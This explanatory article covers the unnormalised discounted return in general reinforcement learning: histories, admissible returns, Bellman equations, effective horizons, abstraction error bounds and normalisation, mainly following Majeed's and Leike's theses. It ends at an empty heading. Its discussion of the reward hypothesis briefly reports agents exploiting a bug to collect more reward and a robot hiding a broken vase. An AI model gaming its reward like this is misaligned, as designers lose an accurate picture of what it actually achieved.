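# The unnormalised discounted objective in general reinforcement learning, compared with other definitions of an agent's goal

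## Agents, histories, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical feedback signal called the reward. Most of the field works with environments in which a manageable set of situations recurs. General reinforcement learning drops that restriction. What happens next may depend on anything that has happened since the start, earlier situations may never recur, and the agent may be able to make mistakes it cannot recover from. Work in this area consists mostly of definitions, theorems and counterexamples about ideal agents, and only rarely of algorithms that can be run.

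An agent in such an environment may act forever and so receive an endless stream of rewards. To compare courses of action, it needs a rule that turns each stream into a single number, called the return. Several rules are in use, and the best behaviour under one is not always the best under another. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, lists the candidates and adopts the unnormalised γ-discounted sum. In this sum, each reward's weight is γ times the weight of the previous reward, where γ is a constant and 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Unnormalised" means that the sum is not divided by the total of the weights.

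### Percepts, actions and histories

At each step, the environment produces a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and network messages, its observations are readings from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The sets of possible percepts and actions are finite. Time is discrete, which fits the robot because its electronics work at discrete frequencies. Agent and environment affect each other only through percepts and actions. Leike notes that this is accurate for a chess program but often false in the real world, where the agent's own hardware is part of the environment.

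Majeed has the environment move first by sending a percept, reasoning that a real system usually starts in a definite configuration to which the agent can react, whereas Leike has the agent move first by taking an action. The choice only changes the numbering. In Majeed's convention, the agent receives percept n, takes action n, and then receives reward n+1, so the return at step n begins with reward n+1.

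The history at step n, written e₁a₁e₂a₂…eₙ, is the full record of percepts (e) and actions (a) up to that point. It is all the information the agent has. Leike describes it as a sufficient statistic (a summary that loses nothing relevant) and adds that in general no simpler one exists. Each step lengthens the record by one action and one percept, so no history ever recurs. The history at step 10 differs from the history at step 7 even if the world looks exactly the same at both steps. With two actions and two percepts there are 2 possible histories at step 1, 8 at step 2 and 524,288 at step 10, and a single run passes through one of them at each step.

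Standard reinforcement learning avoids this growth by assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The latest observation can therefore be called the "state". According to Leike, most Atari video games fit this description if the last four screen frames are combined into one percept. A vending machine that delivers a drink on every third press of its button, and shows the same blank display between deliveries, does not fit. An agent needs the history to count the presses and tell whether the next one will deliver a drink. The machine would become an MDP if it showed the count on its display.

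Such a repair is always possible, because treating the entire history as the state turns any environment into an MDP with infinitely many states. Majeed describes the general setting as a countable MDP in which no state repeats. This helps little with learning, since the usual MDP algorithms estimate how good a state is from repeated visits to it. Many MDP results also assume ergodicity, which means roughly that under any policy the agent gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, so it can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning does not assume this, and some of the sharpest differences between objectives arise in environments with traps.

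### The probability of a history

An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability μ(e | ha) of each next percept e after history h and action a. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | h) of each action after history h. Neither rule has to be simple, and neither has to stay the same over time. Multiplying the probabilities in the order of events yields the probability of a history:

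μ(e₁) × π(a₁ | e₁) × μ(e₂ | e₁a₁) × π(a₂ | e₁a₁e₂) × … × μ(eₙ | e₁a₁…eₙ₋₁aₙ₋₁)

The environment and the policy together determine how likely a history is. Suppose that the first percept is certain, that the agent then presses a button with probability 0.5, and that the first press lights a lamp with probability 0.8. The history "press, lamp" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the agent presses again with probability 0.9 after the lamp lights, and wear on the button lowers the chance of lighting the lamp a second time to 0.6, then the history "press, lamp, press, lamp" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216. The environment takes actions as inputs and assigns no probabilities to them, as Aslanides (2016) emphasises in *AIXIJS*, the write-up of a software demonstration of such agents.

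Returns depend on the whole infinite stream of rewards, so defining their expectations requires a probability distribution over infinite histories. The probability of each finite history equals the sum of the probabilities of all its one-step continuations. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result in measure theory, therefore gives exactly one distribution over infinite histories that agrees with all the finite-history probabilities. Majeed writes this distribution as μ^π, and every expected return is an expectation under it.

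### Rewards as a statement of the designer's aims

Majeed takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Any bounded scale can be converted to this range by subtracting the lowest possible reward and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. For example, a loss, draw and win scored −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 1. Leike allows such rescaling provided the environment's probabilities add up to 1, a condition that matters for environments in which interaction may end.

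Majeed justifies representing a goal as a stream of numbers by assuming the reward hypothesis. It holds that there is a real-valued reward function that leads an agent optimising it to learn the behaviour the designer intuitively regards as best. He supports this by arguing that a designer can usually recognise success, such as a won game of chess or a hot cup of coffee, and can attach the reward to that outcome. If two cleaning strategies leave rooms that the designer cannot tell apart, the designer has no reason to reward the strategies differently.

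The argument does not fully support the assumption. It shows that rewards need not be finer than the designer's judgement, but a robot that hides the broken vase earns as much as one that never broke it, and few designers would call the two equally good. Majeed says that an agent that damages things on the way should ideally not receive its reward, and he acknowledges cases in which agents collected more reward by exploiting a bug. The hypothesis is best read as a stipulation that sets aside the problem of specifying aims in order to study the mathematics of pursuing them. Deriving a reward function from axioms on preferences is a separate matter. History-based theory also does not have to start from rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) formulates a general class of utility functions for the same setting.

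Even a perfect reward function does not determine which policy is better until a return is also specified. Majeed informally describes an optimal agent as one that keeps collecting rewards as large and as frequent as the environment allows, but the policy with the larger rewards can be the one that receives them less often. For example, one policy might collect 0.4 at every step, while another collects 1 at every tenth step and nothing in between. Over a long run the first collects four times as much, but an agent that cares only about the next few steps may reasonably prefer the second when the reward of 1 is about to arrive.

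### Returns, and when they are finite

The return at step n, written Gₙ, assigns one number to the stream of rewards that follows that step. The plain sum of those rewards is an unsuitable definition because it can be infinite even when no single reward exceeds 1. If every reward is 1, the total after T steps is T, which grows without limit. A policy that earns 1 at every second step also has an infinite total, so the plain sum ranks the two policies equally, even though the first earns twice as much over any long stretch.

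Majeed therefore requires a return to be admissible, meaning that at every step the expected return must stay below a finite bound that holds for all policies in the environment. A separate bound for each policy would not be enough. For example, suppose an agent can wait for any number of steps, then receive a reward of 1 on each of the same number of steps and 0 afterwards. Waiting k steps gives a plain sum of k, which is finite, but a longer wait always gives more and waiting forever gives nothing, so there is no best policy.

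Admissibility thus depends on both the return and the environment. For example, suppose a game gives a reward of 1 at each step and stops with probability 1/10 after each step, whatever the agent does. It lasts ten steps on average, so the plain sum of rewards has a finite expectation of 10. General reinforcement learning cannot assume that the interaction will end this way, so it needs a return that stays finite regardless of the environment.

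Discounting provides one. A discount sequence assigns future rewards non-negative weights that have a finite sum, and the remaining weight Γ is the sum of the weights still to come. The discounted return multiplies each future reward by its weight and adds the results. Since no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed Γ under any policy in any environment. With the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, Γ is 2, and a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 2. Leike attaches the weights to fixed time steps, so Γ shrinks over time (2 at the first step, 1 at the second, 1/2 at the third). Majeed lets the weights depend on the present step, the delay and even the history, so an agent can also restart the same list at every step, which keeps Γ at 2. The weights need not follow a geometric pattern, and they may drop to zero after some time step, so that the agent ignores all later rewards.

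### Values

Environments and policies may both involve chance, so an agent can maximise only the expected return. The value V(h) of a policy π in an environment μ is the expected return from history h onwards when the agent follows π. The action value Q(ha) is the expected return when the agent takes action a after h and then follows π. V(h) is therefore the average of the action values Q(ha), weighted by the probability π(a | h) that the policy picks a. The optimal value V*(h) is the least upper bound of V(h) over all policies, and Q*(ha) is the corresponding bound for action values.

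Suppose an agent weights rewards by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, restarting from 1 at each step, and has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.6 immediately and nothing afterwards. "Go" gives nothing immediately and a reward of 1 at every later step. Then Q(stay) = 0.6 and Q(go) = 0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. The optimal value is therefore 1, and a policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 has value 0.8. An agent that considered only the next reward would stay and get 0.4 less than the optimal value.

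In this example, some policy reaches the optimal value exactly. Leike cites a general result that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy if rewards are bounded, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the discount sequence has a finite sum. But optimal values are always relative to a particular environment. In an environment where "go" leads to nothing, the same agent should stay. A learning agent does not know at first which of these environments it is in.

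The standard ideal solution for an agent that does not know its environment is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI weights every computable environment by 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment. It revises the weights as its history grows and takes the action with the highest expected return in the resulting mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI in the same history-based setting. By construction, no agent does better on average under AIXI's weights, though other agents may do better in individual environments (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). AIXI is uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a theoretical gold standard for single agents, but notes that a bad choice of weights can keep it from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

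### Goal and target

Majeed divides the question of how well an agent must do in the environment it actually faces into a goal and a target. The goal specifies which return the agent is to maximise in expectation, and so determines the values V, Q and V*. The target specifies how close to V* a policy must come, and when.

Changing the goal can change which action is best, even for an agent that knows everything about its environment. In the example above, "stay" is the best action if the return counts only the next reward. Changing the target affects which policies meet it but not which action is best. The coin-tossing policy's value is 0.2 below the optimal value, so at that history the policy meets the target if the tolerance ε is 0.2 but not if ε is 0.1.

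When a policy must be near-optimal matters as much as how near it must be. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one at every step, and a policy acts rightly ten times and wrongly ever after. Under the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, its value at the start is 2 − 1/512, within 0.002 of the best possible. After the ten steps, its value is 0, while the best possible is still 2. The policy therefore meets a target of near-optimal value at the start, but not one of near-optimal value at every history. The stricter target is hard to meet for an agent that has yet to learn its environment, because it will usually need to try some bad actions first. One may therefore require near-optimality only in the long run, or only on average over time. Majeed's definition of the discounted framework specifies the goal but not the target, although for his own agents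 he chooses near-optimal value at every history.

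## The unnormalised discounted return and why it was chosen

Definition 2.19 of Majeed's thesis settles the return for the rest of that work. For a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, the return at step n is

Gₙ = Rₙ₊₁ + γRₙ₊₂ + γ²Rₙ₊₃ + …

where Rₙ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step n. With γ = 0.9, the rewards 1, 0, 1 followed by zeros give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The weights restart from 1 at every step, so the agent looks ahead in the same way at step 1,000 as at step 1.

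The definition lets the designer choose γ, and the best action can depend on its value. In the earlier choice between "stay" and "go", "go" is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ), which exceeds the 0.6 from "stay" only if γ is above 0.375. γ can even be 0, in which case only the next reward counts, although Majeed rejects greedy one-step optimisation as a goal and cites chess as a task that requires looking further ahead.

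*Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) uses the same goal for agents that use their whole history. The rewards may also depend on that history, so two winning chess positions can earn different rewards if the agent reached them through different strategies.

### From the return to the Bellman equations

Every term of the return after the first contains a factor γ. Taking it out gives a recursion:

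Gₙ = Rₙ₊₁ + γ(Rₙ₊₂ + γRₙ₊₃ + …) = Rₙ₊₁ + γGₙ₊₁

In the example above, the return one step later is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 is again 1.81. This works because each weight is the same multiple of the one before. Suppose instead the weights were 1, 1/2, 1/10 and then 0, with the sequence restarting at every step. The second and third rewards would have weights 1/2 and 1/10 in the present return but 1 and 1/2 in the next one, and multiplying both weights in one pair by the same number cannot give the other pair.

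The recursion for returns leads to one for values. To find the action value Q(ha), consider each percept e′ that may follow action a, with its probability μ(e′ | ha), and replace the return by the next reward plus γ times the following return. The percept e′ reveals the next reward, r(hae′). The expected return from then on is, by definition, the value of the longer history hae′. Therefore:

Q(ha) = Σ over e′ of μ(e′ | ha) × [r(hae′) + γV(hae′)]

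V(h) = Σ over a of π(a | h) × Q(ha)

Majeed calls this relationship the general Bellman equation, after its counterpart in standard reinforcement learning. The optimal values satisfy a similar pair of equations, in which the best action replaces the average over the policy's actions:

Q*(ha) = Σ over e′ of μ(e′ | ha) × [r(hae′) + γV*(hae′)]

V*(h) = max over a of Q*(ha)

A policy can specify a different action for each history, so its actions after one percept do not restrict its actions after another. The equation for Q* can therefore use the optimal value after each percept separately.

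### Why the recursion never closes

Majeed calls these equations a pseudo-recursion, because no history ever repeats. The equation for a history of ten steps refers to histories of eleven steps, whose equations refer to histories of twelve steps, and so on. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) points out that in an MDP the current state can replace the history. States recur, so an MDP with three states and a fixed policy yields three equations for three unknown values.

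The vending machine from the previous section illustrates the difference. The agent always presses, and every third press delivers a drink, which gives a reward of 1. If Vₙ is the value after n presses and γ = 0.9, then V₀ = 0.9V₁, V₁ = 0.9V₂, V₂ = 1 + 0.9V₃, and so on without end. Someone who knows that the situation after three presses is equivalent to the situation at the start can set V₃ = V₀. This gives V₀ = 0.81 + 0.729V₀, so V₀ is about 2.99, V₁ about 3.32 and V₂ about 3.69.

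The optimal values are still the only bounded solution of the general equations. Suppose two bounded solutions differ by at most δ at any history, where δ is the smallest such number. Each equation multiplies the values at later histories by γ, so the two solutions can differ by at most γδ at any history. Since γ is below 1, δ must be 0.

Without the restriction to bounded solutions, the argument fails. If every reward is 0, the correct value is 0 everywhere, but the equations also hold if every history of length n has the value γ⁻ⁿ. With γ = 0.5, these values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, each equal to half the next. A finite MDP cannot produce such a solution, because a finite list of values is always bounded.

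### The range of values and the effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), because the weights after the first are γ times the whole sum S, so S = 1 + γS. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, every return and hence every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). This holds for every policy in every environment, so the return is admissible without assuming that situations recur, that the agent can recover from mistakes or that the interaction eventually ends. The upper limit cannot be lowered, because a reward of 1 at every step reaches it.

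Although the sum is infinite, most of the weight falls on rewards in the near future. The weight that remains after T rewards is γᵀ/(1−γ), which is a fraction γᵀ of the total. The effective horizon for a chosen fraction is the smallest T for which γᵀ is at most that fraction. With γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 1%, the effective horizon is 459 steps, because ln(0.01)/ln(0.99) is about 458.2. The first 459 rewards therefore carry all but 1% of the weight, and the first 69 carry about half.

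A small fraction of the weight can still be a large amount of reward. With γ = 0.99 the total weight is 100, so the 1% beyond step 459 can add almost 1 to the return, about as much as the best possible reward at the next step. The agent has to look 917 steps ahead before the remaining rewards can add no more than 0.01 in total. The following values come from the same two formulas.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Steps carrying 99% of the weight | Steps after which the rest adds at most 0.01 |
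|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

The horizon moves forward with the agent. At step 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.99 still places 99% of its weight on the next 459 rewards. But it never gives much weight to a single distant reward. It prefers a reward of 0.01 at the next step to a reward of 1 arriving 459 steps after that.

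### Why an optimal policy exists

The optimal value is a least upper bound, so it is not obvious that any policy reaches it. In the earlier example, waiting k steps earns a reward of 1 on each of the next k steps, so no policy is best under the plain sum. Under discounting, waiting k steps is worth γᵏ(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ), which is greatest when γᵏ is close to 1/2. With γ = 0.99, the best wait is 69 steps, which is worth almost exactly 25.

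In general, a policy is optimal if at each history it chooses an action with the highest optimal action value. Such an action always exists when the set of actions is finite. Suppose the agent starts from history h, follows this policy for T steps, and then receives the optimal value of the history it has reached, discounted by γᵀ, in place of all further rewards. Applying the optimal Bellman equation T times shows that the expected return is then exactly V*(h). If the agent instead keeps following the policy after step T, the expected return changes by at most γᵀ/(1−γ). This bound shrinks to 0 as T grows, and the policy's value does not depend on T, so its value must be V*(h).

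Finiteness matters because an infinite set of actions may contain no best one. If action k gives a single reward of 1 − 1/k and nothing afterwards, action k+1 is always better than action k. A near-optimal policy still exists, because at every history a policy can choose an action whose optimal action value is within (1−γ)ε of the best possible. The discounted losses over all steps then add up to at most ε. Majeed reports that near-optimal policies exist for any set of actions and exactly optimal ones for finite sets, citing Lattimore and Hutter's 2014 paper *General Time Consistent Discounting* for both results.

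### Reasons for the choice

Majeed says that discounting is preferred "primarily for its good convergence properties". He says this while discussing which returns stay finite, so he is probably referring to the convergence of the infinite sum. He borrows discounting from economics to obtain an admissible return without further assumptions about the rewards. He says that undiscounted returns either need restrictions on the environment or can fail to penalise an agent for a slow start.

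He also says he leaves the target open so that the same setup can serve several targets unchanged. Neither the recursion nor the range of values depends on the target. In his chapter summary, he mentions the Bellman equations as something the choice provides. He reports that an optimal policy exists under discounting, but does not offer this as an argument for the choice.

Of these three properties, only the recursion with a constant γ favours geometric weights over other discount sequences. The other two are reasons to discount, but any discount sequence with a finite sum keeps returns finite and guarantees an optimal policy under the conditions that Leike cites. None of the three explains why the sum should be unnormalised, since dividing it by the remaining weight would preserve them all. Majeed mentions both versions and gives no reason for preferring the unnormalised one, beyond describing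 geometric discounting as standard.

A further advantage, inferred from how Majeed uses the return, is that it is compatible with standard algorithms. His main subject is abstraction, which maps the infinite set of histories to a finite set of labels, or abstract states. The agent treats these states as if they formed an MDP, which Majeed calls the surrogate MDP. Using the original γ, the agent finds an optimal policy for the surrogate and then applies that policy in the real environment. Because the discounting takes a familiar form, the agent can use existing methods to find the policy.

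One such method is value iteration. It starts with an estimate of 0 for every state. In each sweep, it calculates the expected value, for each action available in a state, of the next reward plus γ times the old estimate for the next state. The highest of these values becomes the state's new estimate. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ = 0.99, the initial error is at most 100, and 459 sweeps bring it below 1. The number of sweeps needed is again the effective horizon, because the estimate after T sweeps is the best expected return from the next T rewards alone.

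Another method is Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience without first estimating the environment's probabilities. After each step, it moves the estimate for the latest state and action towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimated action value in the next state. Its usual convergence proof assumes an MDP. Majeed extends convergence to abstractions in which the next abstract state may depend on the whole history, provided that the optimal action values depend only on the current abstract state and that the agent tries every action in every abstract state infinitely often. The result uses discounted action values throughout, which suggests that the discounted return suits his purpose. The argument from compatibility is not conclusive, though, because he also cites 1998 work by Pendrith and McGarity showing that standard methods in environments that are not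 MDPs can have an unchanging optimal policy if the return is undiscounted.

Majeed says that there is no consensus on the best definition of the return, that discounted and undiscounted returns each have merits and drawbacks, and that discounting fails to produce the intended behaviour in many examples. He leaves the question unsettled and uses the discounted return as the framework for his own results.

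### How the discount factor enters error bounds

The γ that keeps values finite also determines how much value an agent can lose through small errors. Majeed bounds this loss with a lemma from earlier work by Hutter. Suppose that, at every history, taking the policy's action and then acting optimally loses at most ε compared with acting optimally throughout. The agent may lose this much at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

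In chapter 8 of the thesis, this lemma helps to bound the loss in value from an abstraction that gives different history-action pairs the same label. Majeed requires only that pairs with the same label have optimal action values within ε of each other, so their rewards and transition probabilities may be quite different. He illustrates this with a grid in which an agent moves towards a target cell. From one cell, "up" leads to a neighbour with value 3.74 and "down" to a neighbour with value 3.01, and both moves give the same small negative reward.

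He then swaps the destinations of the two moves, adds 0.73γ to the reward for "up" and subtracts 0.73γ from the reward for "down". Both action values stay the same, because the destinations differ in value by 0.73, which is worth 0.73γ one step earlier. The cell can therefore still share a label with its mirror image elsewhere in the grid, even though the two no longer behave alike. An abstraction that compared individual rewards and transitions would have to give them different labels.

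For abstractions of this kind, the optimal values of the surrogate MDP are within 2ε/(1−γ) of the true ones, and the surrogate's optimal policy loses at most 4ε/(1−γ)² in the original environment. The first bound has one factor of 1/(1−γ) because errors accumulate over successive steps. An agent that relies on the surrogate may overestimate one action by 2ε/(1−γ) and underestimate a better one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 4ε/(1−γ) in value. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and by Hutter's lemma this multiplies the maximum loss by a second factor of 1/(1−γ).

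With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 4, when the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound rises to 400, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 with γ = 0.99 requires the action values of pairs with the same label to agree to within 0.000025. These are worst-case guarantees, so an actual abstraction may perform much better.

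Some results in the chapter depend on γ differently. If the abstraction reproduces the rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP exactly, its optimal policy loses no value in the original environment, whatever the discount factor. If histories with the same label agree only in their optimal values V* and not in their action values, the policy has no comparable guarantee, and Majeed cites Hutter's result that a deterministic policy from such an abstraction can do arbitrarily badly in the original environment.

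The discount factor also affects how many abstract states are needed. Another theorem of Hutter's, which the thesis restates, guarantees an abstraction whose optimal policy loses at most ε in the original environment. The number of abstract states is at most

(2 / (ε(1−γ)³))ᴬ

where A is the number of actions. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects the range of possible values. The other two reflect how finely the abstraction must divide that range to keep the policy's loss below ε. For two actions and ε = 0.1, the limit is 400 million states with γ = 0.9 and 400 trillion with γ = 0.99.

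### Splitting one action into several choices

Because A is an exponent, the limit grows extremely fast with the number of actions. In chapter 9, Majeed addresses this by having the agent choose an action through a series of binary choices. Three choices are enough for eight actions. If the number of actions is not a power of two, he adds duplicates. For example, he turns five actions into eight by giving the fifth action three extra labels.

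An intermediate program collects the choices and passes the finished action to the environment. Until the agent makes the last choice, the program repeats the latest observation and gives a reward of 0. The environment does not change, but the agent takes d steps for every original action. If it discounted each of these steps by γ, it would discount each original action by γᵈ and become much less patient.

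For example, suppose that γ is 0.99 and the agent can have either a reward of 0.2 from its next action or a reward of 1 from an action 100 actions later. Under the original return, the later reward is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the agent should wait. If each action takes three choices and each choice is discounted by 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, relative to a reward from the next action, so the agent should take the 0.2.

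Majeed avoids this by using a separate discount factor λ for each choice, with λᵈ = γ. The first real reward arrives after d choices and has weight λᵈ⁻¹. The next has weight λ²ᵈ⁻¹, which is γ times as much, and the pattern continues. The return of the split problem is therefore

λᵈ⁻¹ × (Rₙ₊₁ + γRₙ₊₂ + γ²Rₙ₊₃ + …) = λᵈ⁻¹Gₙ

where n counts original actions. Every policy's value at the start of an action is multiplied by the same positive number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The thesis confirms this relationship both for fixed policies and for optimal values.

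The value of a choice partway through an action depends on the best action it leaves available. Suppose that γ = 0.81 and that four actions, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11, have optimal action values of 5, 3, 4 and 2. Each action takes two choices, so the discount per choice is λ = √0.81 = 0.9. Choosing 0 first is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because 00 is still available, while choosing 1 first is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. After a first choice of 0, the options for the second choice have the original action values of 5 and 3, so the agent selects 00, which is also the best of the four original actions.

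The tolerance for near-optimal policies has to shrink by the same factor as the values. Majeed proves that a policy within λᵈ⁻¹ε of the optimum in the split problem is within ε of the optimum in the original one. Since λᵈ⁻¹ is never smaller than γ, the tolerance shrinks by less than 1% when γ = 0.99, however many choices each action requires.

Splitting actions lengthens the planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 and three choices per action, λ is about 0.9967, and the number of steps that carry 99% of the discount weight rises from 459 to 1,375. But the agent never has to choose between more than two options at once. Majeed describes the resulting limit on the number of abstract states as logarithmic in the original number of actions, whereas the earlier limit was exponential.

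## What normalising the return changes

Normalising a discounted return means dividing it by the remaining weight Γ. In Majeed's return, Γ equals 1/(1−γ) at every step, so normalising multiplies the return by 1−γ. The weights 1, γ, γ², … become 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ², …, which add up to 1. The normalised return is therefore a weighted average of the future rewards and, like the rewards, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.5 at every step gives an unnormalised return of 5 and a normalised return of 0.5.

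### What stays the same

For a fixed γ, the factor 1−γ is the same positive number for every policy and every history. Multiplying all values by it preserves the ranking of policies, so the same policies are optimal. It also preserves ratios, so a policy worth twice as much as another before normalising is still worth twice as much afterwards. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, study conversions between formal versions of reinforcement learning that keep the ranking of agents in each environment. They use the term "scaling transformation" for a conversion that also keeps such ratios, as normalising with a fixed γ does.

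Multiplying the Bellman equation by 1−γ gives its normalised form, which Kim and Lee use. With a bar to mark normalised values, it reads:

Q̄(ha) = Σ over e′ of μ(e′ | ha) × [(1−γ)r(hae′) + γV̄(hae′)]

In the value equation, the reward is now multiplied by 1−γ, and the next value is still multiplied by γ. These coefficients add to 1, so each value is a weighted average of the next reward and the next value. The vending machine's unnormalised values of 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69 become 0.299, 0.332 and 0.369. Just before the drink arrives, the equation gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.299, which is 0.369.

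Mixing the two forms of the equation can make an agent choose the wrong action. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and an agent can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 0.5 at every later step. Waiting has an unnormalised value of 49.5, so the agent should wait. If a programmer adds the full next reward to a normalised later value, waiting seems worth only 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and the agent takes the immediate reward.

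### Tolerances

Normalising shrinks differences between values by the same factor as the values themselves, so the significance of a tolerance ε depends on the scale. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 on the normalised scale is an error of 10 on the unnormalised one. An unnormalised loss of ε is equivalent to losing ε from the next reward alone, whereas a normalised loss of ε is equivalent to losing ε from every future reward.

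A guarantee can therefore look stronger merely because its ε refers to normalised loss. Hutter's limit on the number of abstract states, (2 / (ε(1−γ)³))ᴬ, uses an unnormalised loss of ε. A normalised tolerance ε̄ allows an unnormalised loss of ε̄/(1−γ), and substituting this gives (2 / (ε̄(1−γ)²))ᴬ. For two actions, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit falls from 400 trillion states to 40 billion. It falls because the normalised tolerance permits a hundred times as much loss, not because the abstraction is more efficient.

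Other bounds keep their form. Normalising multiplies both the loss per action and the total loss in Hutter's lemma by 1−γ, so a normalised loss of ε̄ per action can still lead to a total normalised loss of ε̄/(1−γ). The bound 4ε/(1−γ)² on the loss from an abstraction also keeps its form. With γ = 0.99 and a normalised error of 0.01 in the action values, this bound is 400, although no policy's normalised loss can exceed 1.

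The scale also matters when an algorithm approximates returns. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI predicts its own future returns instead of modelling the environment. It adds up the rewards over a finite number of steps, normalises the sum and rounds it down to a multiple of 1/M, where M is a whole number that the designer chooses. The rounding error is always below 1/M, so with M = 100 it can be almost 0.01. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at the next step adds only 0.01 to the normalised return, and rounding can hide almost the whole difference between earning 1 and earning 0 at that step. The closer γ is to 1, the larger M must be for the agent to detect single rewards.

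### Letting γ approach 1

As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient and the unnormalised values can grow without limit. In the earlier example, one policy earns 0.4 at every step and another earns 1 at every tenth step. With γ equal to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the first policy's unnormalised lead at the start is about 3.4, 30.4 and 300.4. Its normalised lead is about 0.34, 0.304 and 0.300, approaching 0.3, the difference between the two long-run averages. Normalised values are the natural choice for comparing discounted reward with average reward because they can converge to the average reward.

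Taking the limit of the normalised value as γ approaches 1 removes any advantage that does not last. Suppose one policy earns 1 at the next step and 0.5 at every later step, while another earns 0.5 throughout. The unnormalised difference is 0.5 for every γ. The normalised difference is 0.5(1−γ), which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and tends to 0 in the limit. The two policies therefore have the same normalised limit, even though the first is better for every γ below 1.

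When a task's expected total reward is finite, the limit of the normalised value as γ approaches 1 cannot distinguish between policies. In the game that pays 1 per step and stops with probability 1/10 after each, the unnormalised value approaches 10, while the normalised value approaches 0. The normalised value of a policy that earned half as much would also approach 0. It is safer to compare policies at each γ and then check whether their ranking stops changing as γ approaches 1. Normalisation does not affect that ranking, so a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is optimal under both versions.

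### Weights attached to fixed time steps

Leike attaches the discount weights to fixed time steps instead of restarting them at each step. If the weight at step t is γᵗ, the total remaining weight Γₜ = γᵗ/(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as t grows. Unnormalised values at step t lie between 0 and Γₜ, so the gap between the best and worst policies also shrinks towards zero.

Without normalisation, asymptotic optimality, the requirement that a policy's value approach the best achievable value as time passes, would be worthless as a test. Suppose that an environment offers a reward of 1 at every step and a policy always earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the policy's unnormalised value is within 0.01 of the optimum from step 66 onwards, and within 0.0003 at step 100, so it satisfies the definition despite having learnt nothing. The same is true of every policy in every environment with rewards between 0 and 1,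 for any discount sequence with a finite sum, because the sum of the remaining discounts shrinks to zero.

Dividing by Γₜ prevents this. The policy's normalised value is 0 at every step and the best possible is 1, so the difference stays at 1. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) includes this division in its definition of value before defining what it means for a policy to become optimal over time. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also divides by the remaining weight before taking the limit of the value as the time step goes to infinity. Without the division, that limit would be 0 for every stream of rewards.

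*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that the normalised value an agent expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true normalised value. The proof uses a number of steps m large enough that later rewards carry at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, so ignoring them changes each normalised value by at most ε. If the expected and true values differ by more than 3ε, the values over the next m steps alone must still differ by more than ε. That can happen only finitely often, because the agent's predictions for the next m steps become accurate. Without normalisation, both values would shrink to zero and so converge even if the predictions never improved.

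*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses the same cut-off to relate the best value in the true environment to the best value under the agent's beliefs. Both arguments require a single m that works at every step. With geometric weights, the effective horizon for the fraction ε is such an m.

Majeed's return avoids the problem without division, because its weights restart at each step. For geometric weights, dividing Leike's weighted sum by γᵗ/(1−γ) cancels the factor γᵗ, which restarts the weights, and multiplies the result by 1−γ. Leike's value is therefore 1−γ times Majeed's. Restarting the weights makes asymptotic optimality meaningful, while the factor 1−γ only sets the scale.

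Dividing by Γₜ does not change which policies are exactly optimal at a given history, because Γₜ is the same for all policies at step t. If the discount weights are all zero after some step, Γₜ is zero from then on and the division is impossible. Leike sets every value to 0 in that case, so every policy is optimal.

### Weights that depend on what happens

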